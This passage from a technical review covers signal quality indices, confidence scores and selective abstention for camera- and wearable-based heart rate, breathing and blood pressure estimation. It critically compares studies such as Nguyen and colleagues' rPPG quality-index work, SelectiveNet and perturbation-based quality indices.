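where $f$ is the frequency of the estimated heart rate. If 80% of the power lies near $f$ and $2f$, the SNR is about 6 decibels. This version depends on the predictor's answer, because $f$ is that answer. A light that flashes 1.5 times a second can produce a strong peak at 90 bpm, and the SNR will then be high even though the peak has nothing to do with the heart. Nguyen and colleagues avoid using the estimate by comparing the whole heartbeat band with the frequencies just outside it, but the flashing light falls inside that band too.

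Template correlation, the score from template matching, works much the same way on video as on a wrist signal, so a regular head movement can also get a high score.

Checking whether extraction methods agree is meant to catch movement that has been mistaken for a pulse. For each method, Nguyen and colleagues average its signal's similarity to the other methods' signals in the same window. If the methods handle colour differently enough, they may not all mistake the same movement for a pulse.

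Strictly, only a check on the pixels tests the input alone, because later checks assess a signal that an extraction method has already produced. This makes little difference when the method is a fixed formula, since the extracted signal then serves the same purpose as the raw signal in a watch. It matters more when a trained network extracts the signal, because the check is then testing the predictor's own output, and some networks produce a pulse where none exists.

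### Early results

Fallet and colleagues ran the same heart rate tracker with and without their index. On nine videos of people turning their heads from side to side, the index cut the error by an average of 45% when the software used the whole face and 42% when it used only the forehead, while discarding 13% and 24% of the data, respectively. On 22 videos of people keeping still, the index discarded almost nothing and the error stayed at about 3.3 bpm. The improvement on the motion videos came partly from giving no estimate when every signal was bad and partly from keeping individual bad signals from influencing the tracker, but the study didn't separate these two effects.

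*More Reliable Remote Heart Rate Measurement by Signal Quality Indexes* (Ernst, Malberg and Schmidt, 2020) combined six signal quality indices into one filter and tested it on videos of people showing spontaneous emotions. The filter improved accuracy most in the green channel, by up to 60%, where accuracy reached 80%. Videos with a lot of motion gained the most. The abstract doesn't give the share of data that the filter discarded, and 80% accuracy would be much less useful if the filter kept 20% of the data than if it kept 90%.

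Gao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A LSTM-Based Realtime Signal Quality Assessment for Photoplethysmogram and Remote Photoplethysmogram*, trained a small neural network to score every sample of a signal, using labels derived from three older indices. On wristband recordings, the average heart rate error was 22.13 bpm for all the data and 2.75 bpm for stretches that scored above 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues cite these figures as an rPPG result, but they come from the wristband. The improvement on face video was smaller, with the error falling from 12.67 bpm to under 4 bpm for scores above 0.23. The highest average score on face video was about 0.25, so the threshold may have left very little of the data, and Gao and colleagues don't report how much.

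Each of the three studies measured its gains against its own system without the quality check. That is a reasonable baseline for a check that drops windows, because dropping windows at random would leave the average error about the same. But the comparison doesn't show why the error fell. A check might lower the error just by keeping windows in which the heart rate is close to average, where even a poor predictor makes small errors.

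### A controlled test on heart rate

Nguyen and colleagues designed their study to rule out such explanations. They tested 11 quality indices and 8 measures of agreement on four public datasets with a total of 75 people. The videos showed people doing breathing exercises, sitting under different lighting, watching emotional film clips or performing stressful tasks. Each ten-second window had seven heart rate estimates, one from each extraction method, and a true value from a finger sensor or an electrocardiogram.

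The researchers made all their choices using data from five other people before looking at the test data. They kept an index only if its relationship with the error had the same direction in all five. Five indices passed for heart rate: the SNR, template correlation and three measures of how jagged or complex the waveform is. Skewness and the perfusion index failed, although each had performed best in a study of contact sensors.

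The researchers used the pool in two ways, the simpler of which was to drop windows. When they removed the 30% of windows with the worst scores, the average error was 11.7% to 25.1% lower than when they removed 30% at random, depending on the dataset. A method with an average error of 10 bpm would therefore have an error of roughly 7.5 to 8.8 bpm on the remaining 70% of windows.

The other use, called fusion, keeps every window but gives more weight to the methods whose signals look best in it. Each method gets a score $s_i$ between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and its weight is

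$$w_i=\frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour good scores. At $\tau=1$, a method scoring 0 gets 2.7 times the weight of one scoring 1, so the result stays close to a plain average. At $\tau=0.2$, which worked best on the five people, the ratio is 148.

With that setting, quality weighting cut the heart rate error by 10.9% compared with a plain average of the seven methods (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 18.4%). Its error was also 15.6% lower than that of the single method that had done best on the five people. That method did poorly on two of the new datasets, while the weighted average's error stayed closer to that of the best method on each one. The table shows errors averaged over the four datasets, and the next part explains its last three rows.

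| | Heart rate error (bpm) | Breathing rate error (breaths per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Single method chosen in advance | 9.78 | 5.15 |
| Plain average of all methods | 9.29 | 4.50 |
| Median of all methods | 8.79 | 4.64 |
| Quality-weighted average | 8.32 | 4.58 |
| Constant guess | 12.10 | 4.37 |
| Closest estimate in each window | 3.42 | 1.35 |
| Closest estimate after shuffling | 4.14 | 1.28 |

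The heart rate gain is fairly small. Taking the median of the seven estimates, which requires no quality information, captures part of it, and the weighted average is only about 5% better than the median. The gain also varies a lot. It was 21.7% on the breathing exercise videos, but on COHFACE, the largest dataset, weighting did slightly worse than plain averaging. The 10.9% figure counts the four datasets equally, although two of them contain only five or six people. Counting every person equally reduces it to 7.9%.

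Weighting can't fix an error that all the methods share. All seven methods pulled their estimates towards 70 to 80 bpm, which was too high for slow hearts and too low for fast ones. This reduced accuracy most on the videos of stressful tasks, where almost a quarter of the windows had a true heart rate above 90 bpm. The weighted average was off by 13.5 bpm on those videos, slightly worse than guessing 79 bpm every time.

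Shared errors may also explain why agreement between methods helped so little, since the method closest to the consensus is a poor choice when the consensus is wrong. Weighting the methods by how well they agreed with the others gave almost the same result as a plain average, and using only the one that agreed most raised the error by 21.8%. Agreement was still useful for working out whether high or low values of each heart rate index were better. By treating the median of the other methods as the truth, Nguyen and colleagues got this right for all five indices without a reference sensor.

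### Why the same indices failed for breathing rate

A camera can also measure breathing, from the movement of the head and shoulders or from slow changes in the pulse signal. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the study with ten methods for estimating breathing rate, and the indices helped little, if at all. Dropping the worst-scored 30% of windows cut the error by only 1.0% to 4.6% relative to random removal, and weighting by quality raised the error by 2.6% relative to plain averaging.

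Always guessing 12.5 breaths per minute, the median rate among the five people, beat the plain average of the methods by 3.1% on average across the datasets, without using the video. The plain average beat the method chosen in advance by 13.5%, but given the constant guess's result, this improvement doesn't show that combining the methods is worthwhile.

Averaging can lower the error even when none of the methods detects breathing. Suppose a person takes 12 breaths a minute and four methods return 7, 10, 15 and 18, more or less at random. Their errors average 4 breaths per minute, but the average of their estimates is 12.5, off by only 0.5. Random errors pull the average towards the middle of the range, where most people's true rates lie. A constant guess is already in the middle, so a method has to beat it to show that it is tracking the person's breathing. Overall, the combined heart rate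 estimates easily beat the constant guess, with the plain average 24% better. The combined breathing estimates were almost unrelated to the true rate, with correlations of 0.22 or less.

The second control concerns the oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the true rate and picks the closest estimate in every window. Its error is often taken as the best that a perfect quality index could achieve, but with ten estimates to choose from, one will often be close by luck. The oracle's error for breathing was 1.35 breaths per minute, compared with 4.50 without it. The nearest of ten random guesses between 5 and 30 would be about 1.1 away from a typical true rate.

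To measure how much of the oracle's accuracy was luck, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled each method's estimates among the windows, left the true rates in place and ran the oracle again. If an estimate contains information about its own window, shuffling should increase the oracle's error. The heart rate error rose from 3.42 to 4.14 bpm. The breathing rate error fell from 1.35 to 1.28 bpm, so the test gave no evidence that the breathing rate estimates contained information a quality index could use.

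A change of reference shows how easily a study without these controls could go wrong. The researchers first took the true breathing rate from the main frequency of a chest belt's signal. When they instead used the time between the belt's peaks and repeated all their choices, the best weighting cut the error by 11.2% relative to plain averaging, about as much as for heart rate. But the estimates still didn't follow the true rate, and on average no combination beat a constant guess. The weighting had favoured methods whose estimates happened to lie near the new reference's typical value.

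The early heart rate studies had neither control, so they couldn't separate information about quality from a bias towards typical values. Their gains are probably at least partly real, since similar indices passed both tests here, but the size of the reported gains is hard to interpret.

The most likely reason for the contrast is the number of cycles. Ten seconds contain 10 to 15 heartbeats but only one to three breaths, and an index can't measure the regularity of a pattern that hardly repeats. On the film clip videos, one of the two indices most strongly linked to the breathing error had a correlation of 0.27 with it. This fell to 0.03 once the researchers accounted for the estimated rate, so the index mostly reflected that rate. Lengthening the window to 30 seconds improved the individual breathing estimates, but weighting them by quality was still no more accurate than plain averaging.

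### Scoring single pulses

Averaging quality over a whole window can hide good pulses among bad ones. Van Putten and colleagues, who work for the company behind the Lifelight app, score each pulse separately. They mainly want to estimate blood pressure, which relies on the pulse's shape and so needs a cleaner signal than estimating heart rate does. Lifelight previously grouped similar pulses and kept the largest group, but this can also throw out real differences between heartbeats.

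Experienced researchers labelled pulses as plausible, borderline or implausible. A plausible pulse rises faster than it falls, peaks before its halfway point and resembles its neighbours. One person labelled the 2,366 training pulses. Two others labelled 394 test pulses from different people, and a third settled disagreements. A small neural network then learned to predict the labels from the shape of a single pulse. Its F1 score was 0.92 for plausible pulses and 0.79 for implausible ones, but only 0.24 for borderline ones. When the researchers merged the borderline and implausible groups, the score for plausible pulses was 0.93.

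The new method found enough usable pulses in 95% of recordings, compared with 58% for the old one. Van Putten and colleagues didn't measure blood pressure or heart rate errors, so the effect of this large gain in coverage on selective risk is unknown. They warn that fixed thresholds can fail when the camera or lighting changes, but both of their datasets came from the same model of iPad, so the test provides little evidence about other cameras.

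### Checking the training videos

A quality check can also be used to choose which videos a predictor learns from. Some rPPG networks train on face videos without measured heart rates, so in principle they could learn from the huge supply of ordinary video. But many of those videos contain no usable pulse. For example, compression can remove the pulse's colour changes from a clip that still looks sharp, and some faces are computer-generated.

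*rPPG-VQA* gives each video two scores. The signal score is the sum of the SNRs of pulse signals produced by seven extraction formulas, with more weight given to formulas that agree with the others. For the scene score, a language model that can process video rates head movement, lighting, skin visibility and camera quality. The signal score counts for 80% of the total. None of the seven formulas is part of the network being trained, so this check is independent of the predictor.

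Dai and colleagues added videos from a collection of celebrity clips to a laboratory dataset. A network called Contrast-Phys, trained on the laboratory videos alone, had an error of 1.72 bpm on a standard test set. Adding all the celebrity clips raised the error to 31.07 bpm, and adding a random selection raised it to 7.86 bpm. Adding the clips chosen by the full method lowered the error to 0.47 bpm. The check therefore made the predictor more accurate without refusing any readings. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether a finished system could use the same scores to decide when to abstain.

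Most of the benefit came from the signal score. Used alone, it gave an error of 0.78 bpm, while the scene score alone gave 6.91, not much better than choosing clips at random. A simple SNR from one extraction formula was also competitive. With the same rule for sampling clips, its average error was lower than that of the two-part score in 3 of 12 comparisons across networks and test sets. Agreement between formulas was more useful here than in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Removing the agreement weights raised the full method's error from 0.47 to 0.82 bpm. However, this method ranks whole videos for training, while theirs combines heart rates within a window, and the evidence for the weights comes from a single network and test set.

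## Relying on the predictor's own confidence

Users want to know whether the predictor's answer is wrong, but a signal quality index only rates the signal. The predictor has information about likely errors that no generic test of the input has, because it learned in training which patterns go with which answers and where those patterns overlap.

A network might check 25 seconds of pulse signal from the wrist for atrial fibrillation. A healthy wearer with a few early heartbeats may produce a clean recording whose rhythm is hard to tell from fibrillation. A quality index based on pulse shape gives this recording a high score, but the network may assign 55% to fibrillation and 45% to a normal rhythm, a near tie that signals a risky answer. Another recording may be noisy enough for the index to reject but still show every beat, so the network gives the correct answer with 99% confidence. Using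 confidence could in principle reduce both the errors and the needless refusals that remained with a perfect input-only check in the earlier worked example.

Confidence is also easy to obtain because a classifier already produces class scores. Designers don't need experts to label signal quality or agree on the slowest plausible heart rate. The same kind of score works for pulse signals, photographs and text, and language models can state a probability in words. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large comparison in which the highest class probability, a simple confidence score, was often hard to beat.

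Relying on the predictor's own confidence works only if that confidence falls when the answer is likely to be wrong. It may not fall when signals are corrupted or conditions are new.

### Chow's rule

If the probabilities are right, deciding when to abstain is simple arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $C_e$ and an abstention costs $C_r$. Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor's answer to this input is right. Answering then costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average, and abstaining always costs $C_r$. The system should answer when

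$$(1-p)\,C_e\le C_r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Chow's rule, which Hendrickx and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper, either answers or refuses each input, whichever has the lower expected loss. If a wrong result has a loss of 10 and repeating the recording has a loss of 1, the rule answers when the probability of being correct is above 0.9. Suppose the predictions for four recordings have probabilities of 0.99, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.55 of being correct. Answering all four has an expected loss of 7.4, and refusing all four has a loss of 4. Chow's rule answers the first two and refuses the others, for an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.9. No other rule has a lower expected loss, because this one minimizes it for every input.

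With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5. The rule therefore never abstains if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

The rule also works for measurements once the designer decides what counts as an error. Suppose a heart rate reading counts as wrong if it is more than 5 bpm off, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 3 bpm, the chance of a wrong reading is just under 10%, so with the same costs as before, the system answers. With a standard deviation of 6 bpm, the chance is about 40%, so it abstains.

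All of this assumes that $p$ is correct. If a network gives 95% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the rule accepts them at an average cost of 2 units, twice the cost of abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimates, as they are in practice. They prefer a method by Tortorella that sets the threshold from the costs and from the rates of correct and false detections on real data.

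A predictor's overconfidence also misleads people who make the decision themselves. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe a clinician who gives a drug if a measurement exceeds a limit. If the clinician sees only a single value above the limit, they know that the true value is more likely than not to exceed it, but not how much more likely. A 95% interval helps because treatment is well supported if the whole interval is above the limit, and another measurement may be worthwhile if the interval crosses it. But if the interval has only an 80% chance of containing the true value, the clinician will be too confident.

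### How a predictor computes its confidence

The simplest score is the maximum class probability, also called the softmax response. A classifier first produces a raw score $z_j$, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The class with the largest $p_j$ is the network's answer, and that $p_j$ is its confidence. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. This penalty is 0.7 when the probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so training heavily penalises confident mistakes on the training data.

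A network that estimates a quantity can predict a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its estimate $\mu$. For a true value $y$, training minimises

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If a blood pressure estimate is off by 10 mmHg, the loss is 13.2 when the network predicted a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, 2.8 when it predicted 10 and 3.7 when it predicted 40. Because the loss rises when the predicted standard deviation is too small or too large, the network learns to predict the typical size of its error. A related method, quantile regression, predicts the ends of an interval directly.

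A single network's predicted variance mostly reflects noise in the data. It doesn't account for how the network might have differed with other training data or another random start. Monte Carlo dropout estimates part of this second kind of uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during use, runs the same input many times, and uses the spread of the answers as the estimate.

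A deep ensemble gets its spread by training several copies of a network from different random starting points. If copy $t$ of $T$ predicts $\mu_t$ with variance $\sigma_t^2$, the total is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac1T\sum_t\sigma_t^2+\frac1T\sum_t(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2.$$

Suppose five networks estimate a blood pressure as 118, 120, 121, 122 and 129 mmHg, each with a variance of 36. The variance between their estimates is 14, which brings the total variance to 50 and the standard deviation to about 7. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout, with repeated runs of one network in place of separate networks.

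Using several networks or dropout multiplies the computation, which matters on a watch. Five networks need five times as much training and five runs per answer, and dropout may need a hundred or more runs per answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reduces the training computation by comparing copies of one network saved at different points during a single training run.

Conformal prediction works on top of any of these methods. The designer divides the size of the error on each held-out example by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, then sorts the results. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest result becomes the factor $q$, and the interval for each new prediction $\mu$ runs from $\mu-q\sigma$ to $\mu+q\sigma$. If new inputs resemble the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true value on average, however poor the predictor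 is. A system can then abstain when an interval is too wide to be useful.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each input. If the intervals contain the true value 98% of the time for the easy three-quarters of inputs but only 66% of the time for the hard quarter, coverage is still 90% overall. The procedure also adds no information about which inputs are hard, because it multiplies every width by the same factor. A simpler version that skips the division by $\sigma$ gives every input an interval of the same width, so the width can't help decide when to abstain.

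### Eight methods on pulse signals

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on PPG in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*. They used two network designs, a fairly simple one and a larger residual network, to detect atrial fibrillation and estimate blood pressure. Besides the methods above, they tested three ways to adjust probabilities or variances after training, using held-out data. For a classifier, temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Venn-ABERS, a relative of conformal prediction, returns a range for each probability.

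The fibrillation data consist of 25-second wrist recordings. An earlier split had produced inflated results, so Bench and colleagues used one that put all of each person's recordings in the same subset and gave the training and test data nearly the same share of fibrillation recordings, about 38%. The table shows results for the larger network. Calibration error is the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, so lower is better.

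| | Calibration error, all recordings | Calibration error, no fibrillation | Calibration error, fibrillation | Fibrillation recordings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.139 | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 61% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 61% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 46% |
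| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 | 52% |

Isotonic regression gave the ensemble the best overall calibration but made its calibration within each class much worse. Bench and colleagues conclude that such adjustments favour average reliability and the more common class.

But the figures for each class partly reflect how they were computed. Suppose a network gives ten similar recordings a 70% chance of being normal, and seven of them are. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher groups the recordings by their true class, the network is right on all seven normal ones and wrong on all three with fibrillation, so its 70% confidence looks much too low for the first group and much too high for the second. The last column is more worrying, because isotonic regression moved borderline cases towards the common class, and the share of fibrillation recordings that the ensemble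 classified correctly fell from 61% to 46%. The test set had only 19 people with fibrillation and five without, so results for other wearers could be quite different.

For blood pressure, the researchers used ten-second recordings from surgical patients, with true values from a sensor inside an artery. One version of the task drew training and test data from the same 1,293 patients, while the other tested on 144 patients who were not in the training data. The table gives the larger network's results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers. It includes how often the true value fell inside an interval that should contain it 68% of the time.

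| | Same patients: average error (mmHg) | Same patients: truth inside interval | New patients: average error (mmHg) | New patients: truth inside interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.3 | 66% | 12.4 | 65% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.4 | 74% | 12.5 | 67% |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6 | 76% | 12.3 | 68% |
| Quantile regression | 9.4 | 65% | 12.6 | 65% |
| Single network, conformal | 9.3 | 68% | 12.4 | 59% |
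| Quantile regression, conformal | 9.4 | 67% | 12.6 | 61% |

Conformal prediction brought the intervals' coverage, the share that contain the true value, close to its target on familiar patients but moved it further away on new ones. For the single network, coverage on new patients fell from 65% to 59%, probably because the 45 patients used to set the intervals were too unlike the 144 test patients, which breaks the method's main assumption. Intervals meant to contain the true value about 95% of the time did much better. The estimates were also poor on new patients, with errors only about 15% to 17% smaller than those from always guessing the median of the training data.

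No method was best for every task. By the researchers' own criteria, an ensemble of the larger network was best for fibrillation, quantile regression with isotonic regression was best for blood pressure in familiar patients, and a plain ensemble of the simpler network was best for blood pressure in new patients. The results also depended on the metric. Adjusting the probabilities made the fibrillation results worse on a metric based on entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes), although Bench and colleagues attribute this to the metric.

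These results show how well the stated uncertainty matches the size or frequency of errors, but not how much the error would fall if a device withheld its least certain answers. Bench and colleagues leave the choice of rejection thresholds to future work.

### How far confidence falls short of a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot study that question by comparing a real system with an imaginary one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a predictor has accuracy $a$ when it answers everything, the best accuracy it can have at coverage $c$ is

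$$A^*(c)=\begin{cases}1, & c\le a,\\ a/c, & c>a.\end{cases}$$

When coverage is at most $a$, the imaginary system can give only right answers. Above $a$, it has to include some wrong ones. The selective classification gap is the difference between $A^*(c)$ and the real system's accuracy at the same coverage.

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports results for a network that correctly classified 93.21% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At 95% coverage, the network rejects the 5% of images ranked least reliable. A perfect ranking would reject only misclassified images, giving an accuracy of 0.9321/0.95, or 98.1%, and an error of 1.9%. Ranking by maximum class probability gave an error of 4.55%, so it achieved about 46% of the error reduction possible with a perfect ranking.

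Rabanser and Papernot show that five sources of loss together limit how large the gap can be:

1. Bayes noise comes from inputs that don't determine the answer. If motion has wiped out the pulse, no predictor can recover it.
2. Approximation error arises when the predictor is too simple to learn the best possible rule.
3. Ranking error arises when the score puts an answer that is likely to be wrong above one that is likely to be right.
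4. Statistical noise comes from choosing thresholds and measuring accuracy on a limited number of examples. Halving it takes about four times as much data.
5. The last source combines imperfect training with distribution shift.

Better confidence scores mainly reduce the ranking error. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the predictor is right on input $x$. The ranking error at a given coverage is the average $\eta$ of the inputs that the system should have accepted, minus the average $\eta$ of those it did accept. Suppose the predictor has a 95% chance of being right on half of all inputs and a 75% chance on the rest. At 50% coverage, the system should accept only the first half. If a fifth of its accepted inputs come from the second half instead, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%, so the ranking error is 4 points. The other 5 points of the gap to 100% would remain even if the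 score reflected $\eta$ perfectly, because it is impossible to tell from the input which of the 95% cases will go wrong.

This explains why rescaling confidence hardly helps. If an adjustment turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.65 but keeps all scores in the same order, the most confident 80% of inputs are the same as before, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. A system that uses Chow's rule can still benefit, because a threshold of 0.9 now corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct, which lets the system choose a better point on the same curve. Some adjustments make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives many inputs the same score, so the system has to choose among them at random.

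Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it can change the order of the confidence scores when there are more than two classes. Suppose input A has one other plausible class, whose logit is 1 below the top one, while input B has four, each 2 below. The confidence is 73% for A and 65% for B. Doubling all the logits, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5, raises A to 88% and B to 93%, so B ranks first. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats this sensitivity to scale as a weakness of softmax scores and proposes using margins between the raw logits instead.

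In practice, the reordering is slight. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Deep ensembles reduced the gap most, because averaging several networks changes the order of the scores. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, reduced it less.

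### SelectiveNet and its re-examination

If ranking is the problem, a network could learn the ranking directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet to learn when to answer while it learns the task. A shared body processes the input and passes its features to three small output networks, or heads. The prediction head $f$ gives the answer. The selection head $g$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system abstains when this number is too low. An auxiliary head $h$ learns the same task as $f$ and is used only during training.

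For $m$ training examples and a target coverage $c$, the network minimises

$$\alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\,\max(0,\,c-\bar g)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1m\sum_i\ell(h(x_i),y_i),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the examples. The first term is the selective risk, with each example counting in proportion to $g$. The network can lower it either by answering better or by reducing $g$ on examples with a high loss. The second term stops it from rejecting too much. With $\lambda=32$, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, a coverage of 70% against a target of 80% adds a penalty of 0.32. The third term makes the body learn from every example. Without it, the network would settle on a subset of the training data before it had learned useful features, and often on the wrong subset.

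Training doesn't produce exactly the target coverage. A network with a target of 75% answered 80% of the test images. A threshold on the maximum class probability, chosen on the training images, gave a coverage of only 64%, probably because the network was more confident on images it had already seen. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected both coverages by resetting the threshold on held-out images, which don't need labels. The table shows the share of wrong answers on CIFAR-10 after this correction. The last row, added for comparison, applies the perfect-ordering bound to the standard network.

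| | 95% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 4.55% | 2.89% | 1.05% | 0.42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.58% | 2.92% | 1.08% | 0.43% |
| SelectiveNet | 4.16% | 2.43% | 0.86% | 0.32% |
| Perfect ordering | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet made about 69 errors in 8,000 answers, compared with 84 for the maximum class probability. It also did better on photographs of cats and dogs. On pictures of house numbers, it did better at 90% coverage and below, but not at 95%. In predicting the strength of concrete, its squared error at 70% coverage was 17% lower than that of Monte Carlo dropout.

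Geifman and El-Yaniv attribute the gains to training the network for the coverage at which it will operate, so that it doesn't waste capacity on inputs it will refuse. Their results support this explanation only weakly. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79% and the one trained for 80% had an error rate of 0.86%, a difference within the margin of error.

The comparison also changes both the selector and the classifier, because SelectiveNet's training produces a different classifier from the standard network. Either change could explain the lower error. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects. They kept classifiers trained with a selection mechanism but ranked the inputs by the classifiers' own scores instead. This worked better at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, without extra computation.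 They conclude that the earlier methods did well because their training produced better classifiers, and that the selection mechanisms were inferior to the class scores. They improved the results further by adding a term to the training loss based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

The finding also covers networks that treat abstention as an extra class. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes one such method, Deep Gamblers, which adds an eleventh class to a ten-class task and uses that class's probability to decide whether to abstain. New work still builds on such designs, so anyone who proposes a selector should also test the same classifier with its selector ignored, to check whether an improvement comes from the selector or from a better classifier.

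The results of Feng and colleagues don't count against separate selectors that use different inputs or learn from errors on held-out data. SelectiveNet's selection head uses the same features as the prediction head and learns from the same examples, so it has little information that the class scores lack. It may also have few mistakes to learn from, since a network usually makes far fewer errors on its training data than on new data. By contrast, an accelerometer check uses information that a pulse-based predictor never receives, and a monitor can be trained on mistakes the predictor made on data outside its training set.

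Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to test whether a separate selector is worth having, which is to train a second model to predict whether the predictor will be right on each input. If the second model does this no better than the predictor's own confidence, there is little ranking error left to remove. If it does better, the predictor's confidence doesn't capture some information about its mistakes, and the size of the second model's advantage indicates how much.

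## Checking whether this predictor can handle this input

A predictor-aware check can use a second model that learns to predict the first model's errors. Other checks add noise to the input to see if the first model's answer changes, or compare the first model's internal values with those it produced when it was right.

Haidamous and Hoog Antink (2026) argue in *Task- and Metric-Specific Signal Quality Indices for Medical Time Series* that signal quality depends on the task, as Syversen and colleagues also hold, and also on the algorithm and how the designer measures errors. One beat detector may work on a trace where another fails. If a detector places each beat 50 milliseconds from its true position, it passes with a tolerance of 150 milliseconds and fails with a tolerance of 20. An input-only check gives the signal the same score in all these cases, so it is at best a proxy for the expected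 error.

Confidence does depend on the predictor, but it can be high even when the predictor is wrong. For example, a network that has learned to treat the strongest rhythm in a wrist signal as the pulse may confidently report a runner's step rate as their heart rate.

### Adding noise to see whether the answer changes

Haidamous and Hoog Antink propose an index that doesn't need a record of the predictor's past errors. They assume that if a small amount of extra noise changes the answer, the signal was too poor for this predictor. The index takes five steps to compute:

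1. Run the predictor $f$ on the window $x$ and store the answer.
2. Generate random noise and keep only the frequencies between two limits, $\theta$.
3. Scale the noise to a fixed, small share of the signal's energy, and limit how much any one sample can change.
4. Run the predictor on the noisy window and use the task's own performance measure $h$ to compare the new answer with the stored one.
5. Search for the frequency limits that make the two answers differ most. The agreement at that point is the quality score.

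If $n_\theta$ is the noise after scaling and limiting, the score is

$$q(x)=\min_{\theta}\,h\big(f(x+n_\theta),\,f(x)\big).$$

By default, the noise has about 1/316 of the signal's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB), so its typical size is about 6% of the signal's. No sample can change by more than about 32% of its own value. The search tries about ten pairs of frequency limits, so the predictor runs about ten extra times for each window. For a classifier, the score is 1 if the predicted class never changes and 0 if it does. For a beat detector, the score is the F1 score between the beats detected before and after the noise is added.

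One recording shows how this differs from an ordinary quality index. The ECG with the lowest score had clear heartbeat spikes that a human expert could easily have marked, and an expert judging by eye would probably have accepted it. But the beat detector had also marked smaller waves and points between beats as heartbeats, so its F1 score against the true beats was only 0.62.

Haidamous and Hoog Antink compared their index with a feature-based index, which combines measures such as skewness, template correlation and agreement between beat detectors, and a learned index, which is a neural network that reads the signal directly. They trained the latter two to predict how well the predictor would do, then tested them on a different dataset. The results are separation margins. A separation margin is the predictor's average performance on windows that score above a threshold minus its average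 on windows that score below, at the threshold that makes the difference largest.

| Task | Feature-based index | Learned index | Perturbation-based index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding heartbeats in an ECG | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.185 |
| Detecting atrial fibrillation from an ECG | 0.023 | 0.086 | 0.369 |
| Detecting atrial fibrillation from PPG | −0.038 | 0.108 | 0.225 |

The perturbation-based index did best on all three tasks. On the PPG task, the classifier was right more often on recordings that the feature-based index rated as poor than on those it rated as good. On the heartbeat task, the detector's average F1 score rose steadily with the perturbation-based index but tended to fall as the feature-based index rose.

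Part of this advantage may come from the change of dataset, because the two trained indices had to apply what they had learned from other recordings and the perturbation-based index did not. The margin also ignores coverage. The researchers chose each threshold on the test data and required only five windows on each side of it, so a very small group could have determined the result in the heartbeat test, which had about 1,500 windows. They also didn't compare the perturbation-based index with the classifiers' own confidence. A little noise can easily change the answer when two classes are nearly tied, so the class probabilities might have identified many of the same recordings without extra computation.

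The index can't detect an error that the noise leaves unchanged, because it compares the predictor's answer with the predictor's own earlier answer, not with the true heart rate. A predictor that always returned 75 bpm would get a perfect score on every window. More realistically, if a runner's arm swing dominates the wrist signal, noise with 1/316 of the signal's energy is unlikely to hide it, so the algorithm will probably keep returning the step rate instead of the heart rate.

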